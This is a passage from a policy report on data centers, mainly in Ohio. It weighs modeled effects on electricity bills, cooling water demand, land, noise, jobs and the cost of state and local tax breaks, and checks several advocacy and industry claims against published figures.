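| Data centers pay no share of new transmission | 1.87 | $18.70 |
| Main case, range over five weather years | 1.28 to 2.26 | $12.80 to $22.60 |

Gas plants beside the data centers reduce the increase mostly by supplying more cheap power where the new demand is, which lowers wholesale prices. In the main case, developers can add gas plants only at sites that already have them, so they can't add any in the places that account for 35% of the new demand.

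The most important assumption is that every project gets built. Companies often announce more sites than they need, and the lower forecasts in PJM show how quickly expected demand can disappear. If the data centers used only half as much power, the wholesale part of the increase would fall from 1.12 cents to 0.71, and at a quarter it would be 0.67. In the model, the increase is therefore noticeable even if most projects fail, though Zhou and colleagues did not estimate transmission costs for these smaller cases. About 8 GW of the total was already operating, and leaving that out reduces the wholesale part to 0.77 cents. The researchers also assumed that all the power would come through the public grid, although some companies plan to generate their own.

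Other choices probably make the estimate too low. The model assumes that demand is known perfectly in advance and that power plants never break down unexpectedly. It also leaves out the part of any price above $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the legal limit on offers in Texas, even though owners of new plants recover much of their cost in those few hours. Raising the price of gas by half even reduces the estimated increase slightly, to 1.56 cents, because the cap excludes more of it. When Zhou and colleagues imitated the rule Texas uses to price scarce reserves, the wholesale part was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the other four years. With transmission added, the results for those four years imply about $28 to $35 a month.

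Zhou and colleagues describe their results as modeled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills. A reasonable reading is that the full build-out would add roughly $10 to $35 a month to bills, for summer months only, and less if many projects fall through.

### Why average rates could fall before 2024

These findings are consistent with the evidence that growing demand often went with lower average rates up to 2024, because the grid had more spare capacity then. In PJM's auction for 2024/25, plants offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM bought. For the following year, the surplus was about 1,000 MW. New data centers are therefore less likely than before to lower the average rate by sharing the cost of existing plants and lines.

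The studies also count different things. Zhou and colleagues add up higher wholesale prices and the cost of new transmission but do not subtract what data centers would pay toward existing lines, so the net effect on a Texas household could be smaller than the model implies.

### The claim of $70 a month

Innovation Ohio, an advocacy group critical of the state's Republican leaders, states in its *Toolkit* for activists that by 2028 an average Ohio family "will pay $70 more per month" because of data center demand. The introduction repeats the figure without the date, which makes it sound as if families already pay the increase. The group cites a publication of 30 September 2025 by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organization, but does not give the household's electricity use, the expected capacity price or the number of data centers behind the figure.

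The forecast may be so high because it dates from September 2025, when PJM's price cap was due to expire before the 2028/29 auction and forecasters could reasonably have assumed much higher prices.

For an average family, $70 a month is probably several times too high. For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, it equals 7 cents per kWh, more than four times the main Texas estimate. At the capped price in the July 2026 auction, that household's whole capacity charge is about $24 a month, and the 38% that the market monitor attributes to data centers is about $9. Even without the cap, the whole charge would be about $42. Data centers also raise energy and transmission costs, as Bowring points out, but adding the highest Texas estimate to the $9 gives only about $45, and this counts some costs twice. A household with electric heating or unusually high use could pay more.

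The toolkit also states that "electricity costs surged tenfold in one year". The capacity price rose roughly ninefold, but capacity is only a fraction of the cost of electricity, and no Ohio household's bill rose tenfold.

### Who pays under the rules

Ohio was early to adopt a large-load tariff, a set of special rates and contract terms that make very large users pay for the equipment that utilities build for them. The state's utility commission approved one for AEP Ohio that requires new, large data centers to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. This protects other customers if a company overestimates its needs or abandons a site, though lines and substations can last much longer than 12 years.

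Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the agreement behind the tariff. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents residential customers and helped negotiate the agreement, says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto households. The tariff does not solve the problem of capacity auction prices, which a data center can raise for everyone else in PJM even if it pays for all the wires it needs. In the Texas model, about two-thirds of the increase would remain even if data centers paid for all the new transmission.

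The ratepayer protection pledge is broader but weaker, because it is voluntary and regulators cannot penalize a company for breaking it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data center companies promised at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases. Bowring argues that companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM even if they want to. In the earlier example, the data centers paid their full $0.5 billion, but other customers' costs still rose by $8.9 billion. A law to make data centers pay for their own power, as Husted proposed in July, would not prevent such an increase unless it also changed the auction.

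Bowring proposes making data centers arrange their own supply, or buying it for them in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Their demand would then no longer raise the price in the main auction, and other customers would not pay for data centers that never open. The plan would help less if data centers signed contracts with existing plants instead of new ones, because the existing plants would no longer be available to everyone else.

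PJM's emergency purchase goes partly in this direction. PJM would divide the cost among regions based on growth in demand from large users, and charge the electricity suppliers in each region. But PJM doesn't control how those suppliers bill their customers. It told FERC that the plan depends on states preventing costs from being shifted onto households, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). New Jersey passed a law in 2026 that Lahvis and colleagues expect to place more of the cost and risk on data centers, and a 2025 Texas law requires a review of how the state divides transmission costs.

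Federal rules remained incomplete at the start of December 2026. FERC had ordered PJM to justify or change its treatment of large users, but consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026). PJM also proposed that it be allowed to cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). This would protect other customers' supply, and would also protect them from higher bills if PJM bought less capacity as a result.

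The next regular auction, for 2029/30, was due in December under the same kind of price cap. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone it until data centers were removed from the demand forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

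## Water, land, noise and air: what measurements at the sites show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the method of removing that heat largely determines how much water the site needs. Companies can usually save water by using more electricity, so a town may not be able to reduce both. Data centers account for little of the country's water use, but one large site can take most of a small town's spare supply on a hot day.

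### How cooling works

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common cooling system as three loops that pass heat from one to the next. The first removes heat from the computers, either with air that fans blow past them or with liquid that flows through plates attached to the chips. The second carries the heat away in chilled water, and the third releases it outdoors. The chip coolant and chilled water circulate in sealed pipes, so the outdoor loop usually uses most of a site's water.

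In an evaporative system, the outdoor loop sprays warm water into a cooling tower as air passes through. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest flows back to collect more heat. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and add fresh water. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air over sealed pipes. It evaporates no water, though some models spray water into the incoming air on hot days. In cool weather, many data centers can switch off their chillers and rely on outside air.

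Companies often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but a data center with a closed loop at the chips can still evaporate water outdoors, so the promise alone is not enough to estimate how much water a site will use. Filling the closed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center needs 124,000 to 396,000 gallons, about what three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

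Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of new data centers in Louisiana where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling when summer demand on the grid peaks. Dry cooling would therefore need 33% to 54% more power during that peak.

Most power plants consume water too, so a full account has to include them. In simplified form, Masanet's equation is

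water consumed = computer electricity × (WUE + PUE × *w*)

WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the number of liters of water the site consumes for each kWh its computers use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The last term, *w*, is the number of liters of water that power plants consume to generate each kWh.

Suppose a data center's computers draw a steady 100 MW and power plants consume 2 liters of water per kWh. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites an estimate that AI data centers have a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.8 liters per kWh of computing electricity, which we use for evaporative cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total electricity to computing electricity, is 1.2 with evaporative cooling and 1.4 with dry cooling. The two PUE figures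 and the power plant figure are invented.

| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the whole site | 120 MW | 140 MW |
| Water consumed on site (million gallons a day) | 1.14 | 0 |
| Water consumed at power plants (million gallons a day) | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| Total water (million gallons a day) | 2.66 | 1.78 |

Dry cooling saves water overall in this example. It would stop doing so only if power plants consumed more than 9 liters per kWh, and published figures for most types of plant are under 5. But dry cooling moves some of the water use to power plants, which may draw on a different river basin, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out. It also adds 20 MW of demand to the grid, which in PJM's territory is already short of capacity. A town that insists on dry cooling to protect its own water supply may therefore raise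 electricity costs for people elsewhere.

Newer AI hardware could weaken this trade-off because warmer liquid can cool it. Masanet calculates that if the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C (104°F), which is rare in Ohio. Older data centers that cool their computers with cold air would not benefit.

### The national total

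Two distinctions explain why published figures for water use differ so much. The first is between withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, and consumption, which is the part that does not return to the source, mostly because it evaporates. Only about 12% of the water from US public systems is consumed, because homes send most of their water back through the sewers. At a typical large data center the share is 74%, according to Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research group. The second distinction is between water a data center uses on site and water power plants use to supply its electricity.

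The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and the power plants that served them consumed another 211 billion. Together, that is less than 1% of US water consumption, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026).

The power plant figure is the less certain of the two. It works out to about 4.5 liters per kWh, near the top of the published range for plants other than dams, so evaporation from reservoirs probably accounts for much of it. Masanet shows that the amount of evaporation attributed to electricity can be arbitrary. Hydropower consumes 84 liters per kWh if researchers attribute all the evaporation from US hydroelectric reservoirs to electricity, but 4.3 if they subtract the water the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest among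 all the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control.

Another estimate of on-site use is similar. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard estimated that 472 large US data centers account for about 300 billion liters (79 billion gallons) of water a year, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). They attributed roughly three-quarters of it to electricity generation, which leaves about 20 billion gallons used on site.

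The current water total is probably higher. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers' electricity use at 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projects 649 by 2030, but the update does not cover water. Google's water use reached a record in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that projects Google supported replenished 7.7 billion gallons that year, about 78% of the fresh water it consumed, which implies that it consumed about 9.9 billion gallons worldwide.

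These amounts are small compared with the largest uses of water. Irrigation takes around half of the fresh water the US consumes, and more than 100 times as much as data centers, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Google puts data centers' consumption at less than 1% of what Americans use on their lawns. The 2023 figure implies withdrawals of about 23 billion gallons, roughly the indoor use of 460,000 homes at Masanet's average of 138 gallons a day.

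The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts on-site use much higher, at about 2% of US water consumption. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because the report also cites the estimate of 17 billion gallons, which is less than 0.1%.

Forecasts vary too much to be of much use for planning. Han and colleagues expect data centers to consume 60 to 110 billion gallons on site in 2030 if they use as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. That would be 4% to 7% of the water that customers of public systems consume, but only about 1% of what those systems withdraw. Masanet combined high and low assumptions from published studies and got estimates from 17 billion to nearly 400 billion gallons. The low figure assumes slower growth and a large shift to efficient liquid cooling, and the high figure assumes fast growth and mostly air-cooled computers with cooling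 towers.

### Why one town can run short

A local water manager has to supply a particular site from a particular treatment plant, so national totals are little help. Cooley and Shimabuku collected water withdrawal figures for 65 data centers around the world, mainly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. Averaged over a year, the median site took 121,000 gallons a day and the largest took 3.9 million. Demand on the hottest day is often six times the average and sometimes more than ten times, according to Han and colleagues, because cooling towers work hardest then. Utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that day, even if they have plenty of water the rest of the year.

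This can cause a shortage even near the Great Lakes. Han and colleagues describe a Wisconsin town where a developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day, while the town's water system had less than 2 million to spare. The developer is paying more than $100 million for upgrades to the system. Reports first described the water as being for cooling and later for fire suppression, so the site may seldom need the full amount, but the town still has to be able to deliver it. In Indiana, a large data center is waiting for 8 million gallons a day that will not be available until 2031. That supply depends on a water project that will cost more than $1 billion, with the state paying part of it.

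In Newton County, Georgia, granting a request for 6 million gallons of water a day could have used up the whole surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said.

Central Arizona is much drier, and 66 data centers were complete or under construction there, according to a 2026 study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Data centers in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, were expected to use about 900 million gallons of water in 2025, or 2.5 million a day. The county's golf courses were expected to use 29 billion gallons, or 79 million a day. The America First Policy Institute cites these figures to argue that fears about water are overblown, and they do show that data centers are a minor user there. Even if data centers used six times as much water on the hottest days, they would use about 15 million gallons a day, less than a fifth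 of what golf courses use on an average day.

But a county average can hide a problem in one city, and Arizona's cities depend heavily on the Colorado River. They can treat and reuse wastewater from homes and offices, but not the water that evaporates from cooling towers. Two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to an analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite. In Texas, data centers could account for 3% to 9% of the state's water use by 2040, including the water used to generate their electricity, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026).

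Ohio has more water, and its main difficulty is the cost of treating and delivering it. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce concluded in a study that data centers put the state in no danger of running out of water within four years, though wastewater could be a bigger problem, according to WYSU's *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (2026). The chamber represents businesses, but none of the other evidence contradicts its main finding.

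Columbus, which supplies much of the state's largest cluster of data centers, is expanding its treatment capacity and looking for new water sources. Its utility planned to raise water rates by 18% and sewer rates by 8% in 2026, according to E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure*. Data centers are only part of the reason, since the city also expects more residents, worse droughts and a semiconductor plant that needs a lot of water. Residents therefore can't tell how much of the increase is due to data centers.

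### Testing the industry's reply

Companies and their supporters say critics exaggerate, and some do. The central Ohio outlet 614NOW said that one data center uses around 500 million gallons of water a day, in a summary carried by Ground News' *Ohio EPA considers allowing data centers to dump wastewater*. That is about 130 times the highest use among the 65 sites in the Pacific Institute's data. Over a year, it would be ten times what all US data centers consumed on site in 2023. The writer may have mistaken a yearly figure for a daily one. Google's campus in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, used 405 million gallons in all of 2024, according to company figures in the Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus data center secrets exposed*.

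Industry groups also argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study by a Virginia legislative commission. Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute tested this against their 65 sites and found that 91% withdrew more than the average large office building, which takes 18,000 gallons a day according to a 2012 figure. The median site withdrew nearly seven times as much. Both findings could be correct, because Virginia has many ordinary data centers, while the 65 sites belong mostly to companies that build very large ones. The Pacific Institute's comparison is therefore more relevant to a town considering a hyperscale campus.

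The argument about closed loops holds for some new designs. Microsoft has announced a design that uses "zero water for cooling", according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *More Than Electricity* (2025). Czerniawski (2026), of the Consumer Choice Center, told Ohio legislators in June that advanced closed-loop systems had reduced water use, but gave no figures. To assess a particular site, legislators would need to know how it releases heat outdoors and, if it does so without water, how much extra electricity that requires.

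Some data centers in New Albany may require 3 to 4 million gallons of water a day, but only when they refresh their systems several times a year, according to the City of New Albany's *Resident Questions*. Refreshes may explain those peaks, but they can't explain most of Google's use. Ten days at 4 million gallons would come to 40 million, about a tenth of the 405 million that Google reported for its campus. The rest averages about 1 million gallons a day over the year, enough for the indoor use of more than 7,000 homes.

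The city says it has not had to ask Columbus for a larger water allocation in ten years, a period that covers all of its hyperscale development. Developers have to state their expected water use before the city negotiates a tax abatement. Some fill storage tanks at night, which reduces peak demand.

Recycled water can largely solve the drinking water supply problem, but most large sites still don't use it. At Google's data center in Douglas County, Georgia, only 13 million of the 422 million gallons withdrawn in 2021 were drinkable, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle?*. Across the 65 sites in the Pacific Institute's data, 76% of the water was drinkable. Columbus is considering recycling water for data centers, but this would need new regulations, millions of dollars and companies willing to contribute, according to Axios' *Columbus explores recycling water for data centers* (2026).

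Google also promises that by 2030 it will replenish more water than it consumes, through projects like those that returned 7.7 billion gallons in 2025. The location of these projects matters more than the total, because restoring a wetland in one river basin does not help a treatment plant in another. Even a nearby project does not give a town larger pipes. Han and colleagues propose that companies instead pay for enough new capacity to leave the host town with as much spare capacity as before.

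### What nobody reports

Much of the argument continues because the public can't see the records. The federal government has never systematically assessed data centers' water use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 1995, the US Geological Survey has not published a separate estimate of water withdrawals by commercial users, the category that once included data centers. In *Analyst Notes*, a column for the data organization USAFacts, Trygve M. (2026) contrasts this lack of data with the detailed federal statistics on farming, fisheries and home construction.

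Local records often don't show how much water a data center uses. Utilities usually combine data centers with their other customers when they report water use, and their contracts with data centers can limit what they disclose. WYSO (2025) reported that the city of Lima, in northwest Ohio, agreed to supply millions of gallons of water a day to a data center whose owner it did not identify. Without the owner's name, residents cannot look up the company's record at its other sites.

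Google and Microsoft publish annual water use for individual sites, but companies rarely disclose peak-day use, the figure water utilities need most. Smaller operators may never report anything. Masanet cites an estimate that US businesses run 13,000 midsize data centers for their own needs, which use about as much water per unit of computing as larger ones.

Data on power plants' water use is also poor. When the nonprofit Ceres studied more than 1,400 plants in seven states, only 194 had reported their water use, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. Ceres estimated the rest from averages for each type of plant.

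Some states are trying to collect more data. Texas regulators are surveying data centers about their energy and water use and must report by the end of 2026. In April, Ohio legislators were considering one bill to require reports on water use and another to ban nondisclosure agreements for local officials, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel.

### Land

Data centers vary so much in size that an average acreage would mean little. By one common definition, a data center can qualify as hyperscale with only 10,000 square feet of floor space, less than a quarter of an acre, while the Stratos project in Utah would cover 40,000 acres.

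Data centers need a modest amount of land in total. Stratos would take about 4.4 acres per megawatt. At that rate, all the growth in electricity use that Smith and colleagues project from 2024 to 2030 would need about 230,000 acres, less than 1% of the area of Ohio. The estimate is rough because it relies on one unusual project and leaves out off-site power plants and transmission lines. Still, data centers are unlikely to use up much of the country's farmland, though a single campus can replace several farms in one township.

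More of these disputes are likely to involve farmland. According to a Pew Research Center analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite, 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. New Albany has avoided some conflict by placing data centers in a business park that it zoned in advance and requiring earth banks, trees and white horse fences to screen them. In farming areas, a developer may first have to get the land rezoned, and neighbors can contest that decision.

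A data center's effect on house prices is hard to isolate. Noise and ugly views could lower prices, while tax revenue that pays for better schools could raise them. Companies also look for cheap land, so prices near a data center may have been low before it was built. A convincing study would compare price changes near a data center, from before construction to after, with changes over the same period in similar places without one.

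### Noise

Cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators add noise during tests. New Albany reports that generators and spare cooling equipment may run for a full day or two when a building first opens, and occasionally after that. The city knows of four noise complaints about working data centers in more than 15 years, and it says companies resolved all of them within days.

The same page describes a much longer-lasting problem with exhaust fans at Google's campus, which nearby residents began to complain about consistently in September 2025. Google hired a sound engineer, monitored the noise and added dampening material, but did not plan to start installing a permanent fix until June 2026. New Albany has worked hard to attract data centers and has an interest in presenting them well, so its admission of a nine-month problem is more persuasive than its count of four complaints.

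New Albany's noise rules help explain how a data center can comply and still annoy people. Noise from an industrial site may not exceed the average intensity of street traffic in the nearest residential district, but there is no fixed decibel limit. Suppose passing cars produce 65 decibels for a tenth of the time and the street is otherwise at 45. The average intensity is then about 55 decibels, because the scale is logarithmic and loud moments dominate. A fan that hums at a constant 55 decibels would meet the standard, but for most of the day and night it would sound about twice as loud as the street. Residents can also complain about sounds that are objectionable because they are intermittent or shrill, which the rules ban, but that test leaves more to officials' judgment.

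### Generators and gas turbines

Backup generators usually burn diesel. Smaller data centers in Ohio often have yards of them, according to Signal Cleveland's *How data centers could affect Northeast Ohio's power grid*. The generators pollute the air when they run, which is normally only during tests and power cuts.

Gas plants that supply a data center directly are a larger concern because they can run all year. New Albany expects data centers to generate as much as 1 gigawatt from off-grid gas plants on their own sites. Running at full output all year, those plants would produce 8.8 terawatt-hours, nearly 5% of the electricity that US data centers used in 2024.

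On-site power reduces demand on the grid, and city officials present it as a way to spare other customers the cost, but it also brings power plant exhaust into the community that hosts the data center. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency regulates these emissions, and the Ohio Power Siting Board reviews major plants. Their permits limit what a plant may emit, so residents who want to know what they are breathing also need measurements taken while the turbines run.

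## Jobs and taxes: what public accounts show about local benefit

The NRSC told AI companies to show Ohioans "who benefits" from data centers. Companies usually cite jobs and tax revenue, and both claims can be partly checked against public accounts. In Ohio, finished data centers employ few people, and the state has given up far more sales tax than it expected. Some Virginia counties collect large sums from data centers, but mainly through taxes that Ohio doesn't levy or that Ohio towns agree to waive.

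### Permanent and construction jobs

Companies seeking a state tax break in Ohio must say how many full-time jobs they will create. The job promises in the table for Cologix and EdgeConneX appear in the Ohio Tax Credit Authority's *Meeting Minutes* (2025, 2026). The local news site Signal Akron reported Cologix's investment. Crusoe's figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*, and Microsoft's come from Ferenchik (2024) of the Columbus radio station WOSU.

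| Project | Investment | Permanent jobs promised | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologix, two sites near Columbus | $1.17 billion | 90 | $13 million |
| EdgeConneX, New Albany | $1 billion | 32 | $31 million |
| Crusoe, Springfield | $444 million | 20 | $22 million |
| Microsoft, New Albany | $420 million | 30 | $14 million |

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government that a typical site may have only 10 or 20 full-time employees but also gives steady work to local electricians, plumbers and other contractors.

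Construction employs many more people than running the data centers does, but only for a few years. Microsoft (2026) expects 350 construction roles a year and 2.2 million hours of work at its three campuses in Licking County, which includes New Albany's business park. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 1,100 years of full-time work, or about three years for each of 350 workers. Microsoft plans to have three data centers running by the end of 2029, with about 50 employees in each. It also estimates that it has supported 450 local jobs since 2024, including restaurant staff and others who depend on the builders' spending. About 320 of the 450 would be on site, based on the company's ratio of 40 extra jobs for every 100 in construction.

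The number of permanent jobs companies have delivered is much harder to find. Even the totals for promised jobs conflict. Bloomberg Government counted 496 in all 19 active state agreements, while a state spreadsheet obtained by Signal Ohio lists 1,058 for Amazon alone and about 30 for each of the other facilities. Amazon's figure may include jobs it promised in return for a separate tax credit. Companies can also renegotiate their promises, as Apogee, an engineering company, did in June 2026, when the Tax Credit Authority let it cut its commitment from 150 jobs to 53.

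Many data centers in New Albany probably have much smaller payrolls than offices or factories of similar size. To keep their property tax breaks, data centers there must bring the city at least as much revenue as the payroll of such an office or factory would. They can count employees' income tax and several other charges toward this minimum, and must pay any shortfall in cash. The City of New Albany's *City Finances* reports that many pay cash every year once construction ends.

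### The promises in Pike County

The biggest promises in Ohio concern the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. The federal government announced the project in March (Newsday, 2026). OpenAI and Nvidia joined on 17 August, the day before the memo's date. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, and will also provide credit support for the first part of the campus.

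OpenAI (2026) expects 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs. SB Energy (2026) promises "tens of thousands of Ohio jobs". Neither company explains how it counts jobs. If OpenAI means 35,000 one-year jobs, an average of about 5,800 people would be at work over the six years.

A gain of 2,500 permanent jobs would be large for a county of about 27,000 people, but that number assumes a campus with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI gives a date only for the first 800 megawatts, which it expects in 2028. Nvidia's credit support covers 4.25 gigawatts, which would mean about 1,300 permanent jobs if employment grows in proportion to capacity.

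OpenAI also describes more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio. Of this, $84 million is credits for Codex, its own programming tool, at $100 for each eligible student in the state. The remaining $80 million is a community fund, half of it from SB Energy. OpenAI has promised to report on local hiring every year, which would show the public how many jobs were delivered. Most other sites have no such public count.

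### How the tax breaks work

Ohio's sales tax exemption, which began in 2013, covers construction materials and the computers and other equipment inside a data center. The state rate is 5.75%, and counties usually add 1% to 2%. In Licking County the combined rate is 7.25%, so a company with a full exemption saves $72.5 million on $1 billion of equipment. It saves again when it replaces the equipment, typically after three to five years. According to Signal Akron, the exemption also covers a gas power plant if an approved data center owns it.

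To qualify, a company must invest at least $100 million over three years and maintain an annual payroll of $1.5 million. At the average salary of about $111,000 that Cologix has promised, this payroll would cover roughly 14 people.

Amazon, Meta and Google have better terms. *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026), a Cleveland.com article, reports that they signed contracts between 2014 and 2018 that exempt any data center they build in Ohio for 15 years, or for 40 if the company invests $8 billion. It says each contract could be worth at least $600 million "annually". "Annually" is almost certainly a mistake, because the estimate assumes $8 billion of total investment, and a combined tax of 7.5% on that would raise $600 million only once. Signal Ohio gives $600 million as each company's total over the full term. That total is a minimum, since the exemption has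 no cap and the companies can invest more.

Towns can grant property tax abatements that waive some or all of the tax on a new building for up to 15 years, or 30 for a "mega-project", but the land remains taxable. New Albany has waived between 65% and 100% for its data centers, according to Signal Akron. Trenton, in southwest Ohio, agreed to waive 75% for 15 years, as WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports.

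### What the exemption costs

Ohio's tax department had forecast that the sales tax exemption for data centers would cost the state about $133 million a year. It actually cost $555 million in 2024 and $1.57 billion in 2025. CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* reports that local governments lost another $167 million in 2024 and $446 million in 2025. Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times the state's early projections, and Texas's also cost far more than the state had estimated.

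These figures show what the states would have collected if companies had bought the same equipment without the exemption. The Office of Ohio Governor Mike DeWine (2026) says exempt data centers in Ohio reported investing $27.2 billion in 2025, and the state's 5.75% sales tax on that amount would be $1.56 billion. But some companies would have built elsewhere if they had to pay the tax, so ending the exemption would bring in less.

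The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimated that without the state's sales tax exemption, data center investment and job creation would fall by about a third. It concluded that governments would end up with about $500 million less, because they would lose other taxes from the missing projects. Its 2025 report came out before the state disclosed the exemption's true cost, so it may have greatly underestimated the sales tax that Ohio would recover. Even if 2025 investment had been a third lower, Ohio would have collected about $1 billion in sales tax on the rest.

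### The subsidy per job at one project

On 1 June 2026 Ohio's Tax Credit Authority approved a 50% tax exemption for Cologix, which rents computing space to other companies. Signal Akron valued the exemption at $42.3 million. For 90 permanent jobs, that is $470,000 per job, more than four years of the average salary. If only a third of the jobs depend on the exemption, as the chamber's estimate implies, it costs about $1.4 million for each job Ohio would not otherwise have had.

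At the same meeting, the authority approved a tax credit for OPmobility, a car parts maker that promised 541 jobs and a $40 million payroll. The credit is 1.968% of payroll for 12 years, so it is worth up to about $9.4 million, or $17,500 per job.

The Cologix exemption could end up costing more than its published value. Half of Licking County's combined sales tax on a single $1.17 billion purchase is $42.4 million, almost exactly the published value, so that figure seems to leave out replacement equipment. It also leaves out local property tax breaks. Delaware County waived half the tax for 10 years at the smaller site, and the city of Johnstown waived all of it for 15 years at the larger one. In return for the state exemption, Cologix has to keep its data centers open for only 13 years, so it could close the Johnstown site before the full property tax is due.

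A development official told the authority that the exemption was a "highly critical factor" in choosing Ohio over Minnesota, Iowa and Canada. The claim may be true, but companies and their local partners have a strong incentive to make it when they ask for a tax break.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, provides the best evidence that data centers can benefit a community. Data centers provide almost half of the county's property tax revenue, according to Bader's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, a post on a Virginia opinion blog. Loudoun aims to keep a reserve equal to 10% of its yearly property tax revenue from data centers in case that revenue falls. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that $127.7 million would slightly exceed that target, which implies that data centers pay a little under $1.3 billion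 a year in property tax.

The money comes largely from a tax on equipment. Loudoun charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of assessed value on servers and other business property, compared with $0.805 on homes and other real estate, according to the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader. Data centers need few public services, since they add no children to the schools. Without them, other property owners would have to pay nearly twice as much to keep county spending the same.

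Data centers also paid Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, $293.7 million in tax year 2024, up 77% from the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). That one-year total may match what OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to generate in state and local taxes over its lifetime, which the company puts at "hundreds of millions." Data center revenue also helped Louisa County, farther south, cut its tax rate on vehicles and other personal property by 15%, according to Cville Right Now.

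### Why Ohio towns collect less

Ohio taxes the equipment of public utilities but not that of ordinary businesses, so its towns cannot copy Virginia's most lucrative tax. Half of Prince William's revenue, $147.1 million, came from equipment, with $144.2 million from land and buildings and $2.5 million from fees. Without the equipment tax, and with a 75% abatement like Trenton's on all land and buildings, Prince William would have collected about $39 million, or 13% of the actual total. Under Ohio's rules the figure would be somewhat higher, because the state's abatements do not cover land.

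Virginia's counties also benefit from a subsidy that the whole state helps pay for, the state sales tax exemption. Loudoun's economic development director called the exemption "incredibly important" to the growth of data centers there, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*. The exemption costs $1.6 billion, which is more than Loudoun collects, and a county can have a large net gain even if the state as a whole does not.

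Ohio towns can still gain from data centers. New Albany collected about $10 million in special development charges from them for tax year 2024, or roughly $900 for each of its 11,000 residents. The city used revenue from Meta's campus to pay for roads, water lines and sewers that opened more than 800 acres to other businesses, including the drug maker Amgen, according to the City of New Albany's *Our Community*. The city expects more property tax as abatements expire. But it makes its revenue look larger by advertising that one data center company generated the equivalent of $178 million in payroll, which comes to $3.56 million in revenue at the city's 2% income tax.

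New Albany also planned its business park for decades and negotiated minimum payments, which a small town facing its first developer may not be able to do. In Franklin County, which includes Columbus and part of New Albany, abatements of all kinds have done little for the wider economy. The Franklin County Auditor's Office's *Tax Incentive Review Council Report 2025* (2025) found that employment followed similar trends in areas with and without the most common type of abatement. Towns often grant these abatements in poorer areas, which might have done worse without them, so the comparison does not prove that the abatements fail. But it shows no large benefit beyond the subsidized companies.

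In August, Republican candidate for governor Vivek Ramaswamy promised lower property taxes near data centers. Any such promise to share the proceeds with residents would depend on governments collecting enough revenue or on companies paying directly.

### DeWine's pause and the legislature's bill

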